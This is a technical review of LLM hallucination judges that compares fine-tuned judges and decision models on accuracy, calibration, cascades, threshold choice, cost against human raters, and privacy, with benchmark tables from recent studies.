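The best-known reason to expect a higher risk comes from Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*. They trained Google's PaLM 2-S to answer factual questions from memory. They counted a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer in many attempts with different prompts before training.

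The model learned unknown facts more slowly than known ones, and learning them made its other answers worse. When it trained only on unknown facts, it answered 37.5% of test questions correctly if training stopped at the best point, but 25.8% after 50 passes through the data. On the facts it had originally known best, accuracy fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. Stopping early, usually after five to ten passes, avoided most of the damage. With early stopping, unknown facts had almost no effect in datasets that also contained known ones.

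*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes a possible mechanism from earlier research, in which learning a new fact makes the words of the answer more likely even in unrelated contexts. A judge with this problem might bring a name from its training data into an explanation where it doesn't belong.

These findings probably matter less for faithfulness judges, because their training examples include the source text and the model can learn to compare texts without memorising new facts. Si and colleagues also made only three passes through the data in supervised training, and Seo and colleagues made two, although pass counts are not directly comparable across different datasets and learning rates. Factuality judges are at greater risk, because if the label "true" depends on a fact the model does not know, training encourages it to memorise the fact or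 guess. Training on explanations from a larger teacher model could cause the same problem for either kind of judge, because the teacher may use knowledge that the smaller model lacks.

Training on labels alone carries a different risk. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) argues that models rewarded only for the right verdict can learn shortcuts and reach it for the wrong reasons. It proposes rewarding a model only when both its verdict and its reasons match human judgement. *Judging the Justification* (2026) compares explanations that reach the same correct verdict and trains the judge to prefer the better-argued one. Both papers study judges that choose between two responses, but the problem should also apply to hallucination judges. FaithLens's explanation reward partly addresses the problem, but it tests the effect of a reason rather than the reason itself.

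Fine-tuning made FaithLens's explanations more useful, raising their average score from 71.9 to 90.4. It is unclear whether it also made them more truthful. One could test this directly by comparing the share of false statements in the model's explanations for the same claims before and after training.

### Remedies

**Returning only a label** keeps users from reading an invented reason, but it doesn't correct wrong verdicts. If the judge invents a discrepancy, users get a false alarm that is harder to investigate without the reasoning. ClearCheck had a macro-F1 of 83.8 with or without written reasoning. Seo and colleagues had trained it on both kinds of response, and a version trained only on direct verdicts scored 80.9. Developers may be able to train a judge with written reasoning and leave it out in use, although the 2.9-point gap could be partly chance.

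FaithLens depends more on its written reasoning. When Si and colleagues removed the reasoning from the supervised training data and kept only the explanations and labels, macro-F1, measured before reinforcement learning, fell from 82.6 to 75.8. An organisation could hide such a judge's reasoning from users, but errors in it could still affect the label.

A developer can require the judge to copy the exact words that support or contradict each part of a claim, then use ordinary software to search the source text for those words. If they are missing, the system discards the verdict or sends it to a person. This would reliably catch invented quotations, such as a sentence about a fare rise that isn't in the ferry text. Requiring a quotation for every part of a claim could also expose details the judge missed, since no quotation from the source would contain "youngest son".

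Misreadings would get through, because "the hunter" and the motion that "carries" are in their source texts. A judge also can't quote something it believes is absent. When a judge reports that an item is missing, such as the date of the chest X-ray, the software could instead search for that item. This works well for names, dates and numbers, but less well for facts that the source text might express in different words.

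Tapwal and colleagues tested a related method, in which the judge had to write notes with quotations before giving scores and a verdict, and could not change the notes afterwards. When the researchers showed misleading labels and then revealed the true ones, judges using this method changed 5–22% of their verdicts, compared with 76–85% for judges that gave a direct verdict. Judges that reasoned through a list of criteria without fixed quotations still changed 76–82%. Each result comes from a single run, and the researchers did not use software to check that the quotations were genuine. The method made judges more consistent, but its effect on fabricated evidence is untested.

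Human reviewers need the source text as well as the judge's explanation, because the explanations in *PRIMEAPE* usually made a coherent case even for wrong verdicts. Seo and colleagues' annotators spent about four minutes checking each example. A reviewer should reach a verdict from the source text before reading the judge's explanation, and can then mark each statement in it as true or false. If the sample includes both right and wrong verdicts, these marks give an organisation a direct estimate of how often its judge hallucinates.

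## Does a judge's confidence show when it is wrong?

A judge that returns a label with no explanation for users to check may still return a probability that indicates its confidence. In the most detailed test so far, judges were right more often when they were more confident, but one made 69% of its errors at a confidence of 0.9 or more.

### Calibration and thresholds

A judge that returns a probability of hallucination flags an output when that probability is above a threshold, usually 0.5. With that threshold, its confidence in the verdict is the probability of the label it chose. If the probability of hallucination is 0.2, the judge passes the output with a confidence of 0.8. A calibrated judge is right on 80% of the verdicts it gives with a confidence of 0.8.

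Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a judge departs from this. Researchers sort the verdicts into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more verdicts:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of verdicts in bin b and n is the total. The table shows the calculation for a hypothetical judge with 200 verdicts.

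| Average confidence | Verdicts | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 88 | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.035 |
| 0.75 | 60 | 42 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| 0.55 | 40 | 24 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.010 |

The weighted gaps add up to an ECE of 0.06. This judge is overconfident overall, with an average confidence of 0.81 and an accuracy of 0.77. That difference of 0.04 is smaller than the ECE because the judge is slightly underconfident in the lowest bin, which offsets some of the overconfidence in the averages but adds to the ECE.

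A judge can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't help to find errors. A judge that gave every verdict a confidence of 0.77 and was right 77% of the time would have an ECE of zero, but its confidence would be the same for right and wrong verdicts. *What (and What Not) are Calibrated Probabilities Actually Useful for?* (2026) makes a similar point: calibrated probabilities are good for estimating a model's average loss, but they don't make the model useful for individual decisions. Finding errors depends on ranking, which researchers measure with another AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

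Wrong reference labels can make a good judge look overconfident. In the earlier example with 7% of the labels wrong, a perfect judge scored 93%, so if it were always 99% confident, its ECE would be 0.06.

The score threshold for flagging a failure matters separately from calibration. *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* (Husain and Saha, 2026) describes a model that scores every failure 0.40 and every sound case 0.10. A threshold of 0.30 would separate them perfectly, but the default of 0.50 would miss every failure.

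### Label probabilities and stated confidence

A language model computes a score for each token it could write next and converts the scores into probabilities. If "hallucinated" scores 2 and "supported" scores 0, and no other label is allowed, the probability of "hallucinated" is e²/(e² + 1) = 0.88 and the probability of "supported" is 0.12.

A stated confidence is a number that the model generates as text, such as the confidence from 0 to 100 that *Reasoning's Razor* asks for. This number need not match the probability of the label. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that language models often state high confidence in wrong answers.

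Label probabilities aren't automatically calibrated either. Cross-entropy training penalises confident mistakes, but only on the training examples, so it doesn't guarantee calibration on unfamiliar material. The comparisons of MiniCheck, FaithLens and HHEM described above measure balanced accuracy or F1, which don't show whether one of those judges is right nine times in ten when it gives a score of 0.9. The best evidence on calibration comes from decision models.

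### Decision models

Decision models return a fixed label with a probability and write no text. Jev, which TypeSafe AI released in September 2026, was the first to use the name widely. It accepts yes-or-no questions, choices from a list and ratings on a scale (Willison, 2026, *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*). Within a few weeks, about ten companies had released something similar (Bennett, 2026, *Decision model benchmark*). Microsoft released its own in October (Smith, 2026, *Microsoft Takes Aim at Jev With a Fast, Cheap Decision Model*).

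In *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, TypeSafe's founder, Almeida (2026), writes that Jev gives calibrated probabilities and "can't hallucinate". Jev produces no explanation in which it could make something up, but its verdicts can still be wrong.

At least one decision model, Perplexity's Decider, is a fine-tuned language model. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes it as an open model made by training Qwen3.8-27B further. About 85% of Decider's 626,033 training examples come from an existing collection of datasets, and an OpenAI model labelled the synthetic ones.

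It is less clear how the other companies built theirs. Almeida describes a new architecture and a training method called "Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions", but TypeSafe could have applied both to an existing language model. Rao and Callison-Burch note that the company has not disclosed Jev's training data. Cloudflare says its Clef model has 27 billion parameters, but the size doesn't show how the model was built. The official documents consulted in the study below don't give even a size for Liquid AI's d1 or OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna.

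A general model can become a decision model with fairly little training. Unsloth, which makes fine-tuning software, added a classification head to Qwen3.5-2B and trained it with LoRA. Accuracy on its main test rose from 33%, roughly chance, to 78%. The resulting model is much like the judges with classification heads described earlier, but users can define their own labels.

### A test on five types of hallucination

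In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) compared five decision models with gpt-6-sol, a general OpenAI model prompted to return a verdict and its own probability estimates. They built 9,852 test items from six public datasets. For each item, a model judges whether a text contains one particular type of error, and some texts are checked for two types.

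The next table shows what the test cost. The decision models' prices are for input only, because the cost of their output is negligible. Using gpt-6-sol costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens.

| Judge | Maker | Price per million input tokens | Cost of all 9,852 items | Average response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decider 1.1 | Perplexity | $0.02 | $0.21 | 0.31 s |
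| d1 | Liquid AI | $0.04 | $0.41 | 0.33 s |
| Jev 1.13 | TypeSafe AI | $0.042 | $0.54 | 0.27 s |
| GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI | $0.10 | $1.04 | 0.26 s |
| Clef | Cloudflare | $0.24 | $2.59 | 0.51 s |
| gpt-6-sol | OpenAI | $2.00 | $30.80 | 2.10 s |

The Decider was the cheapest decision model and the most accurate on four of the five types. The next table gives balanced accuracy as a percentage.

| Type of error | Items | Jev | d1 | Clef | Decider | GPT-6 Luna | gpt-6-sol |
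|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicts a known fact | 1,621 | 75.0 | 67.8 | 72.1 | 78.9 | 77.8 | 81.6 |
| Fabricates or overclaims a fact | 1,616 | 80.7 | 70.5 | 71.2 | 79.9 | 82.7 | 82.0 |
| Conflicts with or goes beyond the source text | 2,675 | 82.5 | 75.8 | 68.2 | 82.7 | 64.0 | 82.7 |
| Contradicts itself | 1,646 | 69.0 | 58.5 | 61.3 | 73.3 | 67.0 | 77.1 |
| Breaks an instruction | 2,294 | 61.8 | 62.5 | 64.5 | 71.1 | 54.2 | 78.9 |

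On faithfulness to the source text, the Decider matched gpt-6-sol at less than a hundredth of the cost. The best decision model was slightly ahead on fabrications but behind by 2.7 points on factual contradictions, 3.9 on self-contradictions and 7.8 on broken instructions. The last two tasks require a judge to compare distant parts of a text or check a list of constraints, which may be harder without reasoning first.

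The Decider and gpt-6-sol tie on faithfulness but make nearly opposite errors. The Decider missed 31.5% of the hallucinated responses and wrongly flagged 3.2% of the sound ones, while gpt-6-sol missed 5.9% and wrongly flagged 28.8%. If 100 of 1,000 answers were hallucinated, the Decider would catch about 69 and raise 29 false alarms, while gpt-6-sol would catch 94 and raise 259. A company's choice between them would depend on which mistake would do it more harm. Some of the answers counted as gpt-6-sol's false alarms may really contain errors, since the faithfulness items come from RAGTruth, whose raters probably missed some.

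The Decider's balanced accuracy also depends heavily on which model wrote the response. It was 85% on responses from Llama-2 models but only 54% on those from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 responses, gpt-6-sol reached 80%. The Decider caught 96% of responses with three or more marked errors and 57% of those with one, so it might do worse on current models' responses if their errors are rarer and subtler.

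The two factual rows combine natural errors with inserted ones. On natural errors by ChatGPT and Llama, all six judges scored between 55% and 71%. On the test set from *HAD*, where GPT-4o inserted the errors, they scored between 73% and 95%. The combined figures are probably too optimistic for natural factual errors.

### How far confidence matched accuracy

All the judges were overconfident on average, the two GPT-6 models most of all. The last two columns below show how often each judge gave a confidence of 0.9 or more, and what share of its errors it made at that level.

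| Judge | ECE | Average confidence minus accuracy | Verdicts at 0.9 or more | Errors at 0.9 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev, d1, Clef and the Decider | 0.083–0.136 | 0.04–0.12 | 25% for Clef | 10% (Clef) to 30% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.187 | 0.18 | 65% | 47% |
| gpt-6-sol | 0.157 | 0.16 | 88% | 69% |

The share of a judge's errors made at high confidence partly depends on how often the judge is highly confident. Clef made 10% of its errors in the 25% of verdicts where it was most confident, so its error rate there was about two-fifths of its overall rate. gpt-6-sol was highly confident in 88% of its verdicts, which contained 69% of its errors, so its error rate there was nearly four-fifths of its overall rate. Its lower confidence was a useful warning, since the remaining 12% of its verdicts contained 31% of its errors.

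The figures for gpt-6-sol are not fully comparable with the others because it stated its own probabilities instead of returning label probabilities. But GPT-6 Luna did return label probabilities, and it had the highest expected calibration error (ECE) of all. Only 77% of the verdicts it gave with at least 0.9 confidence were right. On faithfulness, it wrongly flagged about 70% of sound responses and was right less than half the time at every confidence level from 0.55 to 0.95.

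Confidence separated right verdicts from wrong ones only moderately well. Averaged over the five types, the AUROC ranged from 0.67 for GPT-6 Luna to 0.73 for Clef and the Decider. Confidence was least helpful on broken instructions, where the decision models also made the most mistakes. Their AUROC averaged 0.64 on that task, compared with 0.74 on faithfulness and 0.75 on fabrications.

The dataset explained 58% of the variation in the decision models' overconfidence, while the choice of model explained 15%. A judge whose probabilities are well calibrated on news summaries may therefore be poorly calibrated on customer-support chats.

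### Wrong labels and recalibration

Li and colleagues tested Jev on 3,000 answers from HaluEval, half of them hallucinated, with the evidence supplied. Jev judged 87.3% of them correctly, and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most expensive model in the comparison, judged 88.4% correctly. In a separate timing test on several tasks, 1,000 judgments cost $0.044 with Jev and $12.18 with GPT-6 Astra.

A researcher then relabelled the disputed and apparently missed answers in a sample of 240, without seeing the original labels or the judges' verdicts. With the corrected labels, Jev's accuracy on the sample was 95.8% and GPT-6 Astra's was 98.3%. Both judges had been marked wrong on 26 answers, and the evidence did not support the original labels for 24 of them. Many of the judges' confident verdicts on HaluEval therefore counted as errors only because the labels were wrong.

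This makes it risky to correct a judge's confidence using unchecked labels. A common correction, temperature scaling, divides the model's scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. A constant above 1 makes the judge less confident without changing its verdicts. Li and colleagues fitted a constant of 4.45 for HaluEval, which turns a probability of 0.95 into 0.66. It made Jev's probabilities fit the original labels better on held-out answers, but because so many labels were wrong, it may have lowered Jev's confidence in correct verdicts. On two tests of preference between responses, constants fitted the same way made the probabilities worse.

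The judges' confidence did not show when they were wrong on 200 general responses that they had to check without evidence. Jev agreed with 53.5% of the human labels, at an average confidence of 0.91, and its confidence identified its errors no better than guessing (AUROC 0.498). GPT-5.4 did little better, with 56.0% agreement and an average confidence of 0.96. Decision models may therefore be unsuitable for catching factual errors in free text unless the system supplies evidence.

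### Passing uncertain items to another judge

In a cascade, a judge keeps the verdicts it is confident about and passes the rest to another judge or a person. Liu, Xue and colleagues built one for each type of error from its three most accurate decision models:

1. The most accurate model judges every item.
2. It passes on its least confident verdicts, up to half of them.
3. The second model judges those items and may pass on its own least confident verdicts.
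4. The third model decides whatever remains.

They tried 36 combinations of deferral rates (the share of items that each of the first two models passes on) for each type. The table gives balanced accuracy for the best combination. For the cross-fitted column, they chose the rates on four-fifths of the items and tested them on the other fifth, rotating until every item had been tested.

| Type of error | Passed on by first model | Best single decision model | Best cascade | Cross-fitted cascade | gpt-6-sol | Best cascade's cost, as a share of gpt-6-sol's |
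|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicts a known fact | 30% | 78.9 | 82.2 | 81.7 | 81.6 | 1.3% |
| Fabricates or overclaims a fact | 20% | 82.7 | 84.6 | 84.4 | 82.0 | 3.3% |
| Conflicts with or goes beyond the source text | 20% | 82.7 | 84.6 | 84.2 | 82.7 | 1.3% |
| Contradicts itself | 0% | 73.3 | 73.3 | 73.3 | 77.1 | 0.6% |
| Breaks an instruction | 10% | 71.1 | 71.8 | 71.4 | 78.9 | 1.6% |

The best cascades gained 1.9 to 3.3 points over the best single decision model on the first three types. Those figures are optimistic because Liu, Xue and colleagues chose the deferral rates on the same items they tested on. Cross-fitting reduced the gains only slightly, to between 1.6 and 2.8 points, and they remained statistically significant. On fabrications and faithfulness, the cascades' lead over gpt-6-sol was significant before cross-fitting but not afterwards.

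The cross-fitted results may still be slightly too high, because the models and their order were chosen using the full test set. The comparison also kept every model's threshold at 0.5. On faithfulness, the Decider had far more missed hallucinations than false alarms, so a lower threshold might have improved its balanced accuracy without a second model. Some of the cascade's gain could come from correcting that imbalance.

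Majority voting among all three models was less accurate than the cascade on every type. On three types, it was also less accurate than the best single model, because two weaker models could outvote a stronger one. In a cascade, the weaker models affect only the verdicts in which the strongest model has low confidence.

### When judges share their mistakes

The final judge in a cascade can't correct the first judge's confident errors, because it never receives those items. It also can't correct an uncertain error if it would make the same mistake. A cascade is more accurate than the final judge alone only if the first judge is right more often on the items it keeps than the final judge would have been.

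Rao and Callison-Burch tested cascades that put Jev or the Decider before three low-priced prompted models, scoring essays, dialogue, exam answers and chatbot replies against written criteria. On criteria rated on a scale, the prompted models usually repeated the first judge's confident errors. When Jev was confidently wrong, they gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% expected if errors were independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. With these low-priced models as the final judge, cascades beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points, even with thresholds chosen on the test items. The cascades did save money, often costing less than half as much as the best prompted judge.

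Shared errors help to explain why Liu, Xue and colleagues' cascades worked on some types of hallucination but not others. On faithfulness, the Decider and gpt-6-sol were both wrong on only 13% of the items that at least one of them got wrong. On self-contradictions, this overlap was 50%, and the Decider's overlap with the other decision models was slightly higher. Passing uncertain items to another model helped on faithfulness but lowered accuracy on self-contradictions.

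The low overlap on faithfulness suggests that the Decider and gpt-6-sol might work well together, but Liu, Xue and colleagues tested only cascades of decision models. Li and colleagues paired a decision model with a stronger judge. On HaluEval, they sent an answer to GPT-6 Astra when Jev's confidence was below 0.9, which happened for 17% of answers. The cascade kept 99.8% of GPT-6 Astra's accuracy at 20% of its cost, although they did not choose the threshold in advance.

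A stricter test on new material saved less money. Li and colleagues fixed their procedure before running Jev and GPT-6 Astra on 570 pairs of responses, where the judge had to choose the correct one. Jev alone was 14 points less accurate than GPT-6 Astra. The cascade matched GPT-6 Astra's accuracy exactly, but it had to send 74% of the pairs to GPT-6 Astra and saved only a quarter of the fee. The pairs tested correctness, often in mathematics or code, so the cascade could well save more when judging faithfulness.

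### Choosing a threshold with about 100 labels

Developers can choose a threshold by running the judge on human-labelled examples and comparing the results at different thresholds. Husain and Saha did this for six decision models, using 100 records of an apartment-leasing assistant's conversations and actions. The models had to find failures such as a missed booking, a broader task than finding hallucinations.

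They recommend choosing the threshold by five-fold cross-validation, which rotates the test examples as the cross-fitted cascade test does. They also suggest setting minimum standards before maximising F1. When they required at least 80% precision and 80% recall, only three models could meet both at any threshold: the Decider, GPT-6 Luna and d1-ultra, another Liquid AI model. Tuning helped d1 and Clef Flash more, but not enough to meet the standard, because changing the threshold can't fix a judge's results when its scores for good and bad outputs overlap too much.

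A cascade also needs a confidence threshold for accepting the first judge's verdict. Li and colleagues looked for the lowest threshold that would lose no more than two points of accuracy compared with sending everything to the stronger judge. Choosing the threshold by the average result on about 100 labels had about a 45% chance of losing more than two points on new items.

They reduced that risk to about 5% by requiring a pessimistic estimate to stay within the limit:

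d̄ − 1.645 × s/√n ≥ −0.02

For each labelled item, d is 1 if only the cascade is right, −1 if only the stronger judge is right, and 0 otherwise. Over n labels, d has mean d̄ and standard deviation s. In one case, a threshold of 0.9 lowered accuracy by exactly two points on 100 labelled pairs, so the average loss was within the allowed limit. The pessimistic estimate was a loss of 4.3 points, so the rule gave a threshold of 0.95 instead, which sends more items to the stronger judge.

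The labels need to come from the material the judge will work on. In another test, Li and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.7 using 96 pairs, only 32 of which came from the harder of two benchmarks. On new pairs from that benchmark, the cascade lost 4.8 points. A threshold also applies only to the wording and question type used to choose it. Rewording the instructions changed 4 of 48 Jev verdicts, while repeating the same request 96 times changed none. Bennett likewise found that leading decision models had similar accuracy but differed in how sensitive they were to wording.

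Model updates are another reason to recheck a threshold. These studies used Jev 1.13 and Decider 1.1. TypeSafe AI has since announced version 1.14 in *Jev*, and the Chinese technology site Leiphone (雷峰网) reported the release of Decider 1.3 in November 2026. A developer can keep the labelled examples and run each new version on them before switching to it, which costs a few cents at most for 100 short texts.

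## How do cost and privacy compare with human evaluation?

A fine-tuned judge costs far less per verdict than a person, but it has fixed costs that a company recovers only after checking several thousand outputs. Running the judge on the company's own machines keeps the checked text away from outside raters and model providers. The judge's weights can still retain some of its training data, though the measurements of that risk come from fine-tuned models other than hallucination judges.

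### The cost of a verdict

Si and colleagues calculated the cost of running FaithLens and several hosted models on about 1,200 test items. FaithLens cost $0.10, with a graphics processor rented at $0.80 an hour. Human annotators in a study by Seo and colleagues took about four minutes per example, so one rater would need 80 hours for 1,200 items. The table values this time at $25 an hour, the wage that Niu and colleagues paid the raters of RAGTruth.

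| Judge or rater | Cost of 1,200 items | Cost per item | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaithLens (8B), rented processor | $0.10 | $0.00008 | 86.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Think, hosted | $1.20 | $0.001 | 84.4 |
| GPT-5.2, hosted | $15.30 | $0.013 | 86.1 |
| o1, hosted | $140.60 | $0.12 | 76.8 |
| One human rater | $2,000 | $1.67 | – |
| Two human raters | $4,000 | $3.33 | – |

Four minutes is probably an overestimate for ordinary outputs, because Seo and colleagues' annotators worked on disputed examples, many with long or specialised documents, and had to assess a model's reasoning as well as the claim.

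*When Models Lie, We Learn* (Rykov, Petrushina and colleagues, 2025) gives a much lower figure, roughly estimating that the question-answering part of RAGTruth cost $3,000 to label. If that covers two raters for each of the 5,934 responses, at $25 an hour, a rater spent about 36 seconds on each response. That seems short for marking the exact unsupported words, even though the raters saw six responses to the same passages on one page and had to read the passages only once. At that speed, 1,200 items would cost $300 per rater, still 3,000 times as much as FaithLens.

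Long source texts make human evaluation much more expensive. In the benchmark from *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, source texts average 9,300 characters, or roughly 1,500 words, which takes about six minutes to read. The longest has 94,000 characters and would take more than an hour.

FaithLens's ten cents pays for only about seven and a half minutes of processor time. A chatbot that checks every answer before the user sees it needs a judge running all the time, which would cost about $580 a month at the same rental price. GPT-5.2 would then be cheaper than FaithLens for anyone checking fewer than about 46,000 items a month, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Think for anyone checking fewer than about 580,000. A company that can judge its outputs in batches avoids paying for idle time.

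Belyi and colleagues estimated that their judge costs 97% less than prompted GPT-3.5, but they assumed ten queries a second, or about 26 million a month, which is more than most companies have to check.

### What researchers have paid for labels

Hourly wages understate the cost of labelling because some of the work is unusable. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), crowd workers decided whether "they" referred to one person or several. Their labels cost $40.98 per 100 examples, but discarding the work of unreliable raters raised the cost to $93.33 per 100 usable examples. Labels from carefully recruited local students cost $68.75 per 100.

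Hallucination labels need especially careful raters. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (2025) reports spending $4,581 on human labels for long answers, including platform fees, at $14 an hour. Candidates qualified if their labels on ten trial examples agreed with the machine-made ones at least 40% of the time. Even with that low threshold, finding suitable people took a long time. By comparison, GPT-4 produced labelled training data in 30 languages for about $2,310.

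Two studies of tasks other than judging hallucination report the cost per label for both people and models. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) covers opinions about particular features of something, and *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) covers hate speech in TikTok comments.

| Source | Task | Human cost per example | Model cost per example |
|---|---|---|---|
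| *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* | hate speech | $0.083 | $0.001 (GPT-5.2) |
| *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* | sentiment | £0.41 (three raters) | $0.0025 (self-hosted) or $0.36 (GPT-5.2 Pro) |
| Rykov and colleagues | hallucinated words | about $0.50 (two raters, estimated for RAGTruth) | under $0.01 (GPT-4o) |

A TikTok comment is cheap to label because the rater has no source text to read. Even so, a model is not always much cheaper than people. In the sentiment study, the estimated cost of GPT-5.2 Pro, assuming 10,000 tokens per example, is close to the price of three crowd workers.

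Rykov and colleagues paid $535 for GPT-4o to label their dataset, PsiloQA, which has about 70,000 examples after filtering. They also had three people label 100 examples. On average, the text that any two people marked overlapped by 76.8%, while GPT-4o's marks overlapped with the people's combined marks by 71.0%. The labels are good for the price, but the judge trained on them had the lowest score in Huang and Lane's comparison. This may be because it was trained only on answers to Wikipedia questions, rather than because the labels were cheap.

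### The fixed costs of a judge

Before a company can get useful verdicts from a fine-tuned judge, it has to pay for training examples, the training itself and a test against human labels. Having people label every training example would usually be the largest of these costs. FaithLens was trained on 28,000 examples after filtering. At four minutes per example and $25 an hour, having one person label each example would cost about $47,000. AlignScore, an older judge, was trained on 4.7 million examples. Developers therefore rely mostly on public datasets and machine-made labels.

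Computing costs much less. In *Fine-tuning a local LLaMA-3 large language model*, Hou, Bert and colleagues (2025) describe how a German hospital used QLoRA to train an 8-billion-parameter model to write doctors' letters. The hospital trained it on 14,479 letters, about as many examples as in RAGTruth's training set, and the run took 58 hours. At $0.80 per processor-hour, that would cost $46 on one processor or $93 on two (the paper mentions both set-ups). Five runs, to guard against the kind of failed run that Mulakkayala and colleagues found, would cost less than $500.

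The test needs human labels on the company's own outputs. If only 5% of those outputs contain a hallucination, 1,000 labels will include about 50 hallucinated examples, which is a small sample for measuring sensitivity. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* got more hallucinated examples per label by selecting questions on which one model's answer shared almost no wording with the known correct answer, and 35% of the answers in its benchmark are hallucinated. A company could do the same to measure sensitivity, but it would need a random sample to estimate precision or its ordinary hallucination rate.

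Some of these costs recur, because each new answering model, new kind of document or update to the judge requires new labels and perhaps more training.

### A break-even example

Suppose a company pays people $25 an hour to check every answer its chatbot gives, at four minutes per answer. It considers a fine-tuned judge with these set-up costs:

| Set-up cost | Working | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Training labels | 1,500 answers × 4 minutes × $25 an hour | $2,500 |
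| Test labels | 600 answers × 2 raters × 4 minutes × $25 an hour | $2,000 |
| Engineering | 80 hours × $75 | $6,000 |
| Computing | several training runs and tests | $500 |
| Total | | $11,000 |

Suppose also that 10% of the answers are hallucinated, and that the judge flags 80% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. A person then checks only the flagged answers.

Checking 1,000 answers by hand costs $1,667. With the judge, people check only the 170 flagged answers, which costs $283, including $150 for 90 false alarms. Computing adds about eight cents. The company saves $1,383 per 1,000 answers and recovers the $11,000 after about 8,000 answers.

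Upkeep delays that point. Suppose that twice a year, two raters label 300 new answers ($1,000) and an engineer spends 20 hours on the judge ($1,500). This adds $5,000 a year, which the next table includes.

| Answers a year | People check everything | With the judge, first year | With the judge, later years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | $2,000 | $16,300 | $5,300 |
| 12,000 | $20,000 | $19,400 | $8,400 |
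| 120,000 | $200,000 | $50,000 | $39,000 |

At 1,200 answers a year, the judge never pays for itself. At 12,000, it barely pays for itself in the first year, and an always-on processor would add $7,000, enough to eliminate that year's saving. At 120,000, the judge cuts first-year costs by three-quarters, and false alarms account for $18,000 of the remaining cost.

The result depends heavily on how long a human check takes. If a check took 36 seconds instead of four minutes, both the labels and checking everything by hand would cost less. Ignoring upkeep, the break-even point would rise from about 8,000 answers to about 35,000.

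The example also assigns no cost to missed hallucinations. The judge misses 20 hallucinations in every 1,000 answers. If human reviewers caught all 20, checking every answer by hand would be worth the extra money when each missed hallucination costs the company more than about $69. People miss errors too, so the real threshold is higher.

A prompted hosted model is harder to beat on price than human evaluation. It needs no training labels and less engineering, which might save $6,000 of the set-up cost. FaithLens is about $12.70 cheaper than GPT-5.2 per 1,000 items, so with equal accuracy a fine-tuned judge would have to check about 470,000 items to recover that $6,000. It might never recover it against the cheapest decision models, which cost even less per item in Liu, Xue and colleagues' test.

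Small differences in accuracy matter more than any of these prices. If a judge's specificity falls by one percentage point, people have to check nine more false alarms per 1,000 answers. Those checks cost $15, which is more than the price of judging all 1,000 answers with GPT-5.2. A company whose staff review the flags should choose the more accurate judge first and compare computing prices afterwards.

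### Where the text goes

Source texts often contain customers' messages, medical records or unpublished business documents. The choice of checker determines who receives them.

| Checker | Who receives the text | What can still expose it |
|---|---|---|
| In-house raters | employees | staff access, and copies in the labelling software |
| Contracted raters | a vendor or crowd platform, and its workers | copies outside the organisation |
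| Hosted model | the model's provider | stored requests |
| Local judge | the organisation's own computers | logs, staff who review flags, and the judge's weights |

Niu and colleagues hired the raters for RAGTruth through a professional vendor. This was a minor privacy concern because the material was news articles and public questions. Sharing patient records with a vendor would require contracts and access controls, and perhaps someone to remove names first.

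Using a hosted model instead of human raters means sending the text to a company that may store it. Hou and colleagues noted in early 2025 that OpenAI kept ChatGPT conversations for 30 days to monitor misuse, even for users who had turned off their chat history. Such terms change and often differ for business customers, so an organisation should check the current contract.

Belyi and colleagues write that hosting their judge on a local processor guarantees "privacy that 3d-party API's cannot". This is one of the few statements about the privacy of a hallucination judge, but it is an argument by the judge's developers, not a measurement. A local judge removes one outside recipient, but it doesn't protect text that the organisation has already sent to a hosted model to get the answer. The judge's operators can still keep logs, and its written explanations may repeat private details from the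 source text.

Running a judge on a rented processor, as in FaithLens's ten-cent estimate, also puts the text on another company's hardware. An organisation that needs the text to stay on its premises has to buy a processor unless it already owns one.

Training a judge can itself send private data to an outside company. Belyi et al. and Si et al. both relied on a larger teacher model, but their examples came from public datasets. If a hospital used a hosted teacher on its own records, every record in the training set would go to the teacher's provider, even if the hospital later ran the finished judge locally. The hospital could avoid this by training on public data, using its own staff as raters, or running an open teacher model on its own machines.

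### What the trained weights can retain

A fine-tuned model can store parts of its training data, so sharing its weights or adapter may reveal them. In a mild example, Hou and colleagues' letter-writing model correctly added the clinic director's name to a letter although the name was not in its input, and it had learned an individual doctor's writing habits. The hospital had left private details in the training letters, and Hou and colleagues say they cannot rule out that someone could extract such details from the model.

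Researchers have studied this risk in LoRA adapters in three main ways. None of the models in the table is a hallucination judge.

| What the researchers measured | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How much of some planted secrets the adapter stored | Qwen2.5, 0.5B | 92% of the information in two-digit codes and 60% in eight-digit numbers |
| How often generated text copied the training text | GPT-2, 124M to 1.5B | almost never |
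| How well a record's presence in the training data could be inferred | Llama-2 | AUROC of 0.72 to 0.78 on three datasets |

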